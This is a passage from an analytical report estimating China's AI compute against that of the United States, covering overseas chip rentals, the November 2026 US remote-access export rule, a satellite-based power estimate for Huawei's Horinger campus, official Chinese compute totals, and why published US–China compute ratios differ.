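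Adding the 1.03 million H100e to ChinaTalk's 1.82 million on the mainland raises China's total by 56% and its share of a world total of 20 million from about 9% to 14%.

A later forecast is for remote access to rise to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) ("China gets around US sanctions through the cloud") took the number from a South China Morning Post report on a study by the Institute for Progress. This forecast is easy to confuse with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which covers all of China's compute in early 2026, including chips on the mainland.

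| Institute for Progress | 2026 (H100e) | End of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | about 1 million | 2.8 million |
| Everything else | about 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

In a forecast published in October 2026, remote access provides over 40% of the growth in China's compute, and its share of the total rises from 22% to 32%. The US government restricted remote access a few weeks later, so the forecast is better read as what might have happened without the new rule.

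### Does distance prevent training?

ChinaTalk doubts that the remote compute it counts is useful for large training runs because of latency, the delay before a signal arrives. If that were right, the Johor chips would add to China's inference capacity but not to its training capacity.

The delay between Beijing and Johor is small. They are about 4,500 kilometers apart, and light takes roughly 45 milliseconds to make the round trip through optical fiber. That would be far too long for two chips working on the same step of a training run. But if ByteDance runs the whole job in Johor, the chips exchange data inside the data center, and the engineers in Beijing only have to send instructions and receive results.

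Moving the training data isn't much of an obstacle either. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens take up 59 terabytes at four bytes each, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 hours.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which is evidence against the argument that latency prevents Chinese companies from training models there. Latency does, however, prevent a lab from combining its chips in Johor and Beijing for a single ordinary training run.

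A reader commented below the article that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger barrier than latency. ChinaTalk's author agreed that the restrictions were a big barrier but replied that latency mattered too. The reader's argument is stronger, but data rules don't affect all work equally. A lab can train a model abroad on public web pages and computer code without exporting anyone's personal data. It would be harder to fine-tune a model on Chinese users' conversations in Malaysia, or to answer their questions from there, because every prompt would leave China.

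Rented chips abroad are therefore better suited to initial training and serving foreign customers than to serving Chinese users. They matter more in a comparison of training capacity than their share of the H100e total implies. Halving the H100e conversion weights of Huawei's 910B and 910C for training, as the evidence on their performance suggests, cuts ChinaTalk's mainland total from 1.82 million to about 1.47 million H100e. Remote access would then make up 41% of China's training capacity instead of 36%, since most of the rented chips are probably Nvidia's and need no discount.

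### Counting a rented chip twice

If an analyst counts American compute by ownership and Chinese compute by use, the Johor chips appear in both totals. Suppose American companies own 15 million H100e and rent 1 million of them to Chinese companies, which own another 1.8 million.

| Method | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership for both | 15 | 1.8 | 8.3 |
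| Ownership for the US, use for China | 15 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Use for both | 14 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

The second row counts a million H100e twice. Correcting this changes the ratio by only 7%, because a million is a small part of the American total. Changing the boundary from ownership to use changes the ratio much more.

Counting one country's chips by location and the other's by use can count a chip twice or leave it out. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms. On that basis, a chip in Virginia rented to Alibaba counts for both countries. The Johor chips count only for China, but if Oracle rented them to an American lab instead, they would count for neither country.

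Even a consistent count by use can count the same chip for both countries if it includes chips that a company could rent but hasn't. ChinaTalk notes that some of the chips in its remote total are presumably also available to American customers. The simplest solution is to divide each data center's chips between countries according to the chip-hours their companies use. If ByteDance used 60% of the chip-hours in Johor and American labs used the rest, 150,000 H100e would count for China and 100,000 for the United States.

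Smuggling estimates can overlap with remote access too. Epoch AI's figure covers only chips that physically entered China, but some of the chips Epoch attributes to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, may have stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers from there. Those chips would belong under remote access, and adding the two estimates might count them twice.

### The rule of November 2026

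For years, US export controls covered the sale of a chip but not the rental of its computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not subject to its export rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exemption on 19 November. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center they know will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so ByteDance can't avoid the rule by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary. The same restriction applies to Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

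"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s or 220 B300s would reach that limit. Linked data centers count together, so spreading the chips across connected sites doesn't avoid the limit.

The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Oracle could avoid that requirement, which exempts American companies if certain reports are filed, but it would still need a licence because its customer is ByteDance. Services that were already running have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. After that, a data center without one could "face future export restrictions".

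The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case, and the requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those social media companies use to choose what people see. ByteDance could therefore keep using some of its rented chips to recommend videos. Those chips would still belong in a count of all the chips Chinese companies can use, but not in an estimate of what they can use to train language models.

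The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States, because it restricts only chips that go abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from China. The Carnegie Endowment thinks they have probably preferred other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders. That preference could weaken if Malaysia becomes harder to use. Li reported in DIGITIMES's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed a broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. It had not become law by early December.

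So far there are only reports of how companies have reacted. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean newspaper's report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders. Some data center operators with Chinese customers are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

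If these reports are accurate, the rule is already slowing the growth of remote access. They don't show that Chinese companies have lost capacity they were already renting, and the February deadline is still more than two months away. According to Rhodium Group, the US government has also added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to a trade blacklist. This will make it harder to separate the rule's effect from that of other measures.

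If every overseas rental ended, ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute would fall by 36%, from 2.84 million to 1.82 million H100e, and the Institute for Progress's forecast for the end of 2027 by 32%, from 8.8 million to 6.0 million. China's totals by location and by ownership would not change. The American total counted by use could rise, because Oracle could rent the Johor chips to an American lab instead.

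Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the US–China gap in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. But that scenario also includes a crackdown on smuggling and the withdrawal of H200 licences. Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, losing all remote access would by itself widen a 6:1 gap only to about 9:1.

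## Checking the total against power, workloads and official figures

The published inventories of Chinese chips depend heavily on one another. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both base their Huawei counts largely on SemiAnalysis' estimate. If SemiAnalysis misjudged how many dies and memory stacks Huawei had obtained, all three inventories would be wrong in the same direction and still agree. An independent check has to use other evidence, such as the electricity the chips use, the workloads they run, or the Chinese government's published totals.

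### Power at Horinger

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment in proportion to its load. Much of that equipment is on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used such images to estimate the compute at one of China's largest AI sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia.

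The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the North zone because its roofs have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers tend to be over ten times as power-dense as the industry average. That left four buildings. They used the type, size and number of these buildings' cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that estimated that their computing equipment could draw 286 megawatts.

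Not all of that capacity is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the campus's entry in a directory of data centers, assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the area. That lowers the figure to 216 megawatts. One building, which accounts for 46 of those megawatts, had shown no sign of operating. Satellite images of the other three show colored ghost images of moving cooling fans and, at one building, what looks like water vapor above the towers. Those three buildings draw an estimated 170 megawatts.

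The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips begin operating four months after Huawei sells them. On that basis, the first building, running since June 2025, holds a mix of 910Bs and 910Cs, and the other two hold only 910Cs. This gives about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs in operation, which works out to 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At roughly 0.76 H100e per 910C, the total comes to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

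The amount of compute a given power supply can support depends heavily on the chip. Epoch AI expects another building to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, and its projections imply that this building will need 135 megawatts for 37,000 H100e. At that rate, the 170 megawatts in use today would support only 47,000 H100e instead of 81,000. Cottier and Bye can rule out 950DTs in the present buildings only because they know roughly when Huawei sold each type of chip.

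The study is a weak test of the sales estimates because the Horinger site would contradict them only if it needed more chips than Huawei was estimated to have sold. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would account for about 11% of them. If Huawei had sold half as many, Horinger would account for about 23%, which is also possible.

A survey of many sites would be a much better test. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. If other sites with Chinese chips are similar, the 904,000 H100e of domestic chips in ChinaTalk's inventory need about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as eleven sites the size of Horinger. Cottier and Bye searched the major data center hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by the company VNET in Ulanqab and another Huawei campus in Wuhu. Most of the domestic chips must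 therefore be in smaller data centers, unless the inventory is too high.

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Across the study's range for Horinger, Colossus 2 is between 8 and 31 times as large. The gap between the two countries can differ from the gap between their largest sites, because a country can have the same total in a few giant sites or in a hundred medium ones. National estimates by location show a smaller gap of about 8 to 1, with about 14 million H100e in the United States and 1.8 million in mainland China. The comparison of single sites is more relevant to the largest training run each country could attempt.

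### Workloads

ChinaTalk's second study, which estimates compute from the workloads of Chinese AI services and labs, arrived at 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk's chip count was about 2.7 million at the time. The two researchers didn't share their numbers until both had finished.

ChinaTalk estimates that China needs 237,000 H100e running around the clock for inference. The largest share, about 50,000, serves businesses whose software calls a model directly. ChinaTalk based that figure on what OpenAI has disclosed about its biggest customers and a guess that Chinese business demand is 40% of American demand. Recommendation systems need another 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses need 45,000, the estimate the author is least confident in. About 300 million casual users, who send a few short queries a day, need only 1,000 H100e in total.

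Inference chips can't be busy all the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep spare capacity for peaks. ChinaTalk assumes they are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk bases its estimate of training demand on DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, which include the later stages of training. It raises that figure by half in case Chinese labs underreport, then assumes several large runs a year at each of five major labs and adds smaller labs, state institutions, and video and driving models. The total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 runs of DeepSeek-V3's adjusted size. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, so China needs 128,000 H100e for training.

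Together, these add up to a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk divides this by a fleet-wide utilization of 20%, the share of all Chinese chips at work at a given moment, to get 2.8 million H100e. A utilization of 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

This last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips waiting for the next run. At a given moment, 237,000 are working on inference and an average of 34,000 on training, for a total of 271,000. Dividing that by the 20% utilization rate gives about 1.4 million H100e (range 0.9 to 2.7 million), half the published 2.8 million. Reaching the published figure would require a utilization rate just under 10%, slightly below the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

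Even without this problem, the agreement between the two studies would be weak evidence. The low ends of the four parts of ChinaTalk's inventory add up to 1.7 million H100e, and the high ends to 4.8 million. The demand estimate runs from 1.9 to 5.6 million. With ranges this wide, the central figures can easily match by luck, as the demand study's author also says.

Official figures on token use allow another test. The head of the National Data Administration, quoted by Fujian Provincial Government (2026), said that China was using 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026. ChinaTalk converted the usage of OpenAI's customers at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. At that rate, 140 trillion tokens a day would occupy 7.3 million H100e around the clock, far more than China has by any of the estimates above. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports 21,100 trillion tokens for the whole of 2025,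 and even that year's average daily use would need 3 million H100e.

For 237,000 H100e to handle the March volume, each would have to process about 25 million tokens an hour, or 6,800 a second. That is possible if most of the tokens are input, especially repeated context the chip has already processed, or if they go through small models. These conversion rates differ by a factor of 30, and nobody can choose between them without knowing what the officials count as a token.

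Growth in token use is an equally poor guide to growth in chips. China's daily token use rose from just over 1 trillion to 100 trillion during 2025, and its stock of chips can't have grown nearly that fast. ChinaTalk's scenario in which inference demand grows fivefold in 2026 implies 11 million H100e by the end of the year, while the Institute for Progress forecast 4.6 million based on supply.

### The official total

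The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI compute. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the National Data Administration put it at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. One petaFLOP/s is 1,000 trillion operations per second. Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026) ("China's intelligent computing power ranks second in the world") specifies that the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, so an analyst should divide it by the H100's 16-bit speed:

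1,590,000 × 1,000 trillion ÷ 989 trillion = 1.61 million H100e

The result would be very different at another precision.

| If the official total were in | H100's peak (trillion/s) | China's total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1,979 | 0.80 million |
| 16-bit arithmetic (as stated) | 989 | 1.61 million |
| TF32, Nvidia's shortened 32-bit format | 495 | 3.2 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 67 | 24 million |

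The last row exceeds the world's stock of about 20 million H100e. Ignoring precision leads to odd claims in the press too. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares a later official total, 1,882 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s), with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers by 64-bit arithmetic. The article says the official total would be between 120 and 230 exaFLOP/s by the Top500's standard, which explains a factor of 8 to 16 of the gap. Much of the rest arises because China no longer submits its best machines and the ranking covers only individual supercomputers.

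The official total of 1.61 million H100e is about 12% below the 1.82 million that ChinaTalk counts in mainland China. The official total is better evidence than the demand study because the government has sources that ChinaTalk lacks. But it isn't clear which chips the government includes. Owners of smuggled chips may not report them, which would make the total too low. Officials may also include older and cheaper Nvidia cards that Epoch AI and ChinaTalk leave out, which would raise it. These two errors could cancel out, so the official total could be close to ChinaTalk's by accident.

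The government also monitors only part of this capacity directly. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*, reports that a national platform could monitor 857,000 petaFLOP/s in December 2025, or 54% of the end-of-year total. Officials must have estimated the rest or collected the figures in some other way. The platform could assign work to only 96,000 petaFLOP/s, but that reflects how many data centers have joined the scheme. Those outside it may be working normally for their own customers.

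The trend gives another reason for caution. The table converts the official totals at 16 bits.

| Date | Official total (exaFLOP/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | 2.21 or 2.43 million |

The first figure comes from *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025), a study of AI infrastructure by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The March figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Two official figures for June 2026 differ by 10%. A Xinhua item carried by the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) gives 2,185 exaFLOP/s, while Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of the National Institute of Data Development as saying 2.4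 million petaFLOP/s, or 2,400 exaFLOP/s.

In the second half of 2025, the total rose by 802 exaFLOP/s, or 811,000 H100e. That is more than the roughly 690,000 H100e that Chinese companies shipped in the whole year, by IDC's count of cards, and Nvidia's legal sales had almost stopped by then. Smuggled chips and chips that had been waiting for installation could have made up part of the difference. Otherwise, the government must have started counting capacity that it had missed before. According to Gu, the official total was also 53% higher than the 1,037 exaFLOP/s that IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast for 2025.

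Older official figures can't be used to extend the table backwards. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives 280 exaFLOP/s for the end of 2024, but this covers all kinds of computing and uses 32-bit arithmetic. Comparing it directly with the 788 for June 2025 would make AI computing alone appear almost three times as large as all of China's computing six months earlier.

### CAICT's global shares

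CAICT also estimates each country's share of the world's computing power, and its estimates put China much closer to the United States than any chip inventory does. The most recent shares are for 2023 and appear in its annual "blue book" on computing power, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025).

| Machines | World total (exaFLOP/s, 32-bit) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General servers | 497 | 36% | 28% |
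| AI servers | 875 | 43% | 33% |
| Supercomputers | 25 | 54% | 20% |
| All | 1,397 | 41% | 31% |

General servers run websites, databases and office software, and most are of little use for large AI models. Including them and the supercomputers raises China's total by half, from 289 to 435 exaFLOP/s. But they don't explain why China looks so close to the United States, because the American lead is 1.3 to 1 whether we count all machines or only AI servers.

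The more likely explanation is the way CAICT counts AI servers. It multiplies the number shipped each year by the average performance of an AI server that year, then adds up the results for six years. If it uses a worldwide average, a Chinese server full of chips weakened to meet export rules counts as much as an American one with eight H100s. CAICT's figures suggest it does something like this. China received about 330,000 of the 1.18 million AI servers shipped worldwide in 2023, or 28%, fairly close to its 33% share of AI compute. CAICT also says the United States overtook China in AI compute only in 2023, which would mean China had led the world until then.

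The date also matters because much of the American construction boom came after 2023. By CAICT's estimates, China's share of all computing power had already slipped from 33% in 2021 (*White Paper on China’s Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, 2022) to 31% in 2023.

The blue book's totals are even harder to use than its shares. CAICT converted AI performance to 32 bits, and China's 289 exaFLOP/s would equal 0.6 million H100e if that means Nvidia's TF32 format, but 4.3 million if it means ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The higher figure is far above ChinaTalk's estimate for early 2026, let alone 2023. The blue book also gives a national total of 230 exaFLOP/s for computing power installed in data centers and similar facilities in 2023. That is about half the 435 exaFLOP/s that CAICT gets from server shipments for the same year and at the same precision.

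### Idle capacity

Many chips in Chinese data centers seem to be underused. Zhang Jin, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, said at a 2026 trade conference in Shanghai that average GPU utilization in China's AI computing centers was below 30%, according to 凤凰网's *告别跑分竞赛* (2026) ("Farewell to the benchmark race"). Zhang blamed poor scheduling and memory split into pieces too small to use. The same article gives an industry average of 30% to 40% when describing a product from the software company 范式智能 that reportedly raises utilization above 65%. Both companies sell services that compete with badly run data centers or promise to fix them, so they have a reason to stress the problem.

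GPU utilization usually means the share of time a chip is running any program, which is different from MFU. A chip that is busy 30% of the time and reaches 40% of its peak while busy delivers 12% of its peak overall. The article doesn't define Zhang's figure, which may also include chips that nobody has rented.

Analysts could also confuse rack occupancy with utilization. CAICT's blue book puts occupancy at nearly 60% for Chinese data centers in 2023. Empty racks hold no chips, so occupancy is no reason to discount a chip inventory. It does matter for estimates that start from buildings or power, which is why Epoch AI applied its 76% figure at Horinger.

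The United States doesn't seem to have a comparable average. The US government doesn't publish a national total for AI compute because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it in different ways, as The Star points out. American chips also sit idle at times.

Discounting only the Chinese total for idle time would overstate the American lead, an easy mistake when only China has a published average for how busy its chips are. If American capacity were 7 times China's at rated performance and Chinese chips were busy 30% of the time, the adjusted ratio would be almost 12 to 1 with American chips busy 50% of the time, but less than 5 to 1 with them busy 20% of the time.

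Whether to discount idle chips depends on why they are idle. If a data center has too few customers, its chips are still available, and the government or a large lab could use them. Other chips are idle because customers can't get their models to run on them. Huawei, Hygon, Cambricon and MetaX each have their own programming tools, and 凤凰网 describes companies and public agencies that have computing power but can't run their applications on it. Those chips add little to China's capacity until someone adapts the software.

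## Why published US–China ratios differ

Published comparisons of Chinese and American AI compute range from a Chinese lead of almost 3 to 1 to an American lead of 100 to 1. The Chinese lead comes from a 2021 white paper by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. According to The Hindu, the paper put China's share of the world's "smart" computing power at 52% and the United States' share at 19%. The American lead is a forecast for 2027 from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The table also includes *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a set of export scenarios from the Institute for Progress (IFP).

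| Source | Chinese side | Compared with | Stock or flow | Unit | Boundary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, 2021 | 52% of "smart" computing power | US share, 19% | Stock | Operations per second | Country | China ahead, 2.7 to 1 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025 | 15% of performance in a cluster dataset | US share, 75% | Stock | Operations per second | Location | 5 to 1 |
| IFP, October 2025 | 167,000 B300-equivalents made in China | 5.2 million obtained by the US | Flow, 2026 | TPP | Country, with no exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 |
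| Institute for Progress, December 2025 | Chinese production | US acquisitions | Flow, 2026 | 8-bit or 4-bit speed | Same as above | 21 to 1 or 49 to 1 |
| McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei's output | Nvidia's output | Flow, 2025–2027 | TPP | Company | 20 to 1 at the lowest, 100 to 1 at the highest |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Just over 5% of world compute | Five US companies, 71% | Stock, end of 2025 | H100e | Ownership | About 14 to 1 |
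| ChinaTalk, 2026 | 2.8 million | World total, 20 million | Stock, early 2026 | H100e | Use | 14% of the world |
| National Data Administration, 2026 | 1.59 million petaFLOP/s | No figure | Stock, end of 2025 | 16-bit speed | Location | Second in the world |
| Somala and Bye, September 2026 | Huawei's output, 880,000 | Nvidia's output, 23 million | Flow, 2026 | H100e | Company | 26 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 10% of compute sold since 2022 | US share, 72% | Stock | Rated performance | Location | 7 to 1 |

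The official Chinese comparison is a rank, which doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. China Daily's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025) reported the same rank for August 2025, when China's official total was half as large.

Some figures change meaning when people repeat them. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the United States had accumulated roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power. The study he cited found that the United States had 75% of the computing performance in the study's dataset, which covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives a fivefold American lead from Epoch AI and a tenfold lead from the research organization RAND, but the RAND figure covers only high-performance GPU clusters.

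The world totals used as denominators also go out of date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gave the total as of January. ChinaTalk's estimate is 14% of the world's compute if the total is 20 million, but would be 19% using the January figure of 15 million.

### The CFR forecast

McGuire wrote in December 2025 to argue against the H200 sales, which President Trump had just announced. The forecast takes each chip's TPP from the two companies' published roadmaps and multiplies it by an assumed number of chips.

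| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei makes only 910Cs in 2025, equal numbers of 910Cs and 950s in 2026, and only 950s in 2027. The 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, compared with about 12,800 for the 910C, so five times as many chips give Huawei only about three times as much compute. Nvidia's average TPP per chip rises instead. McGuire assumes each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of the company's production in its first year and 80% in its second.

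Later estimates of Huawei's production have been closer to the high case than McGuire expected. McGuire described 800,000 chips in 2025 as double the highest public estimates, but Epoch AI now uses 800,000 as its central figure. A quarter of those chips, however, were the weaker 910B. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had put 2025 output at 805,000 and expected it to fall to about 300,000 in 2026.

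For 2026, McGuire's median case works out to 660,000 H100e and the high case to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 is between them. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share at just under 4%, about the same as in McGuire's high case, but this is partly a coincidence. McGuire assumes more compute from Huawei and also more from Nvidia, because TPP counts the B300's 4-bit speed.

McGuire argues that a fuller analysis would show an even larger American lead, for three reasons. One is that the forecast leaves out companies other than Nvidia and Huawei. Google's chips would add 34% to Nvidia's 2025 total, while Cambricon's would add only 12% to Huawei's. But this omission appears to hardly affect the ratio under IFP's broader estimates. IFP estimates that Nvidia makes 63% of American AI compute, so including other American chips multiplies the American total by 1.6. It also estimates that including other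 Chinese designers multiplies Huawei's total by 1.5.

McGuire also says that TPP ignores the benefits of low-precision arithmetic. That is true of FP8, but TPP does include part of Blackwell's 4-bit advantage. The GB300's 4-bit speed gives it a TPP of 60,000, which is 4.7 times the 910C's and consistent with McGuire's statement that the best American chips are about five times as powerful. Using the GB300's 8-bit speed instead would lower the ratio to 3.1.

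The third reason is that Huawei's chips underperform their specifications. This is probably true, but McGuire's evidence is weak. McGuire's claim about training cites the 60% figure for the 910C, which is an inference result of uncertain origin. The comparison is with the H100 in one place and with the H200, which has much faster memory, in another.

McGuire's policy conclusion depends on sales volume. Three million H200s in 2026 would have given China 3 million H100e, compared with the 2 million H100e that Huawei would make in 2027 in the high case. Nvidia has since sold fewer than 100,000 Hopper chips under license.

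### The IFP scenarios

IFP published its first analysis in October 2025, when the US government was considering sales of the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with half of a B300's performance at about half the price. It estimated that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 and that US customers would get 75% of whatever didn't go to China. For Chinese production, it averaged two forecasts for Huawei, 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, and added half as much again for other designers:

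6.89 million × 75% ÷ 167,000 = 31

The other scenarios add American chips to China's side. If supply is elastic, chipmakers can produce extra chips for China, but otherwise every chip China gets is one that another customer loses.

| Scenario for 2026 | American compute reaching China (B300-equivalents) | US lead, elastic supply | US lead, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
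| Exports banned, some smuggling | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative B30A sales | 1.1 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline B30A sales | 2.0 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales by all US chipmakers | 3.1 million | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The smuggled amount is only 4% of American production, but it cuts the lead by almost two-thirds because China's own production is so small. IFP based the 4% on Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024, which has a very wide range, so the scenario's figure of 11.7 is much less certain than it looks.

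The US government did not approve the B30A, so only the first two rows are relevant. The forecasts of Chinese and US production behind them both now look too low. IFP's Chinese forecast of 167,000 B300-equivalents equals about 630,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei alone, which would make 1.3 million if other Chinese designers again added half as much. Correcting only the Chinese forecast would lower the ratio from 31:1 to 15:1. But Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia is also higher than IFP's. Scaling that estimate up with IFP's market shares would give the United States about 27 million H100e and a ratio of 21:1.

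In December 2025 the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200, this time measuring American chips at a fixed precision. With no exports or smuggling, the US lead was 21 to 1 at 8 bits, or 49 to 1 if American companies could fully use their chips' 4-bit speed. The lead had been 31 to 1 when measured in TPP, because TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half of an 8-bit one. Unrestricted H200 sales would have reduced the lead to between 1.3 to 1 and 4.0 to 1 at 8 bits, or between 2.1 to 1 and 6.7 to 1 with full 4-bit use.

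The December analysis also disputes Nvidia's claim that Blackwell chips deliver 30 times the H200's inference performance. It attributes a factor of 2 to comparing 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell with 8-bit on the H200, and a factor of 3.5 to using a workload that runs slowly on poorly networked H200s. It then divides by 2.5 to account for the H200's lower price, which leaves Blackwell with 1.7 times the H200's performance per dollar. The networking correction is the most debatable, because it assumes that H200s could be linked in larger groups than the eight-chip servers Nvidia now supports. Without that assumption, the institute's industry sources put Blackwell's advantage per dollar at 2.5 to 5 times for typical large mixture-of-experts models.

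Ratios of manufacturing capacity can be far larger than ratios of finished compute. IFP estimates that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor wafers in 2025, or 170 to 180 times after allowing for China's lower yields. The ratio for HBM was 3,090 times. Yet IFP puts Huawei's output that year at 1% to 4% of American production, because Huawei was using stockpiled foreign dies and memory.

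### The case for Huawei as a near competitor

US officials reached a very different conclusion from McGuire and IFP. According to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), Trump allowed the H200 sales after concluding that they carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. According to Axios' summary of the report in *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025), officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed on par with Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack.

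This is reasonable as a comparison of two systems. CloudMatrix has higher peak throughput than the rack at 16 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, a GB300 rack is ahead, with 1,080 quadrillion operations per second against 614 quadrillion for CloudMatrix, which has to use 8-bit integers instead.

Huawei needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia to match one Nvidia rack, as the House Select Committee on China pointed out, and it can't make enough of them. McGuire calculates that even in the high case, Huawei's 910Cs would fill fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia's chips would fill almost 300,000 racks. IFP adds that the best Blackwell servers deliver 2.5 times as much processing per watt as CloudMatrix, although electricity is less of a constraint in China than chips are.

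The officials also believed that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, while Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei was reportedly preparing to make 600,000. Epoch AI now estimates 430,000, plus about a million weaker 950s. Even if Huawei made three million 910Cs, they would equal 2.3 million H100e, a tenth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year.

Some arguments for selling Nvidia chips to China don't depend on how much compute Huawei produces. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H200 a "lagging" chip that could take market share from Huawei, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Sacks also acknowledged that Beijing had seen through the plan and was rejecting the chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and was a $50 billion market growing by about 50% a year, as quoted by Geopolitechs. He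 argued that Chinese companies would build their own alternatives if Nvidia stayed out, a claim that can't be tested with a compute ratio.

Huawei has made bolder claims. Board member Tao Jingwen said in August 2025 that Chinese hardware companies should be able to "largely overcome" the limits imposed by US restrictions. He said Huawei had installed more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province, with a total of 75.8 exaFLOP/s. That is 318 trillion operations per second per card, which matches the 910B's 16-bit rating. The total is equivalent to 77,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's estimate, Nvidia will sell that much compute about every 29 hours in 2026.

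### One inventory, many ratios

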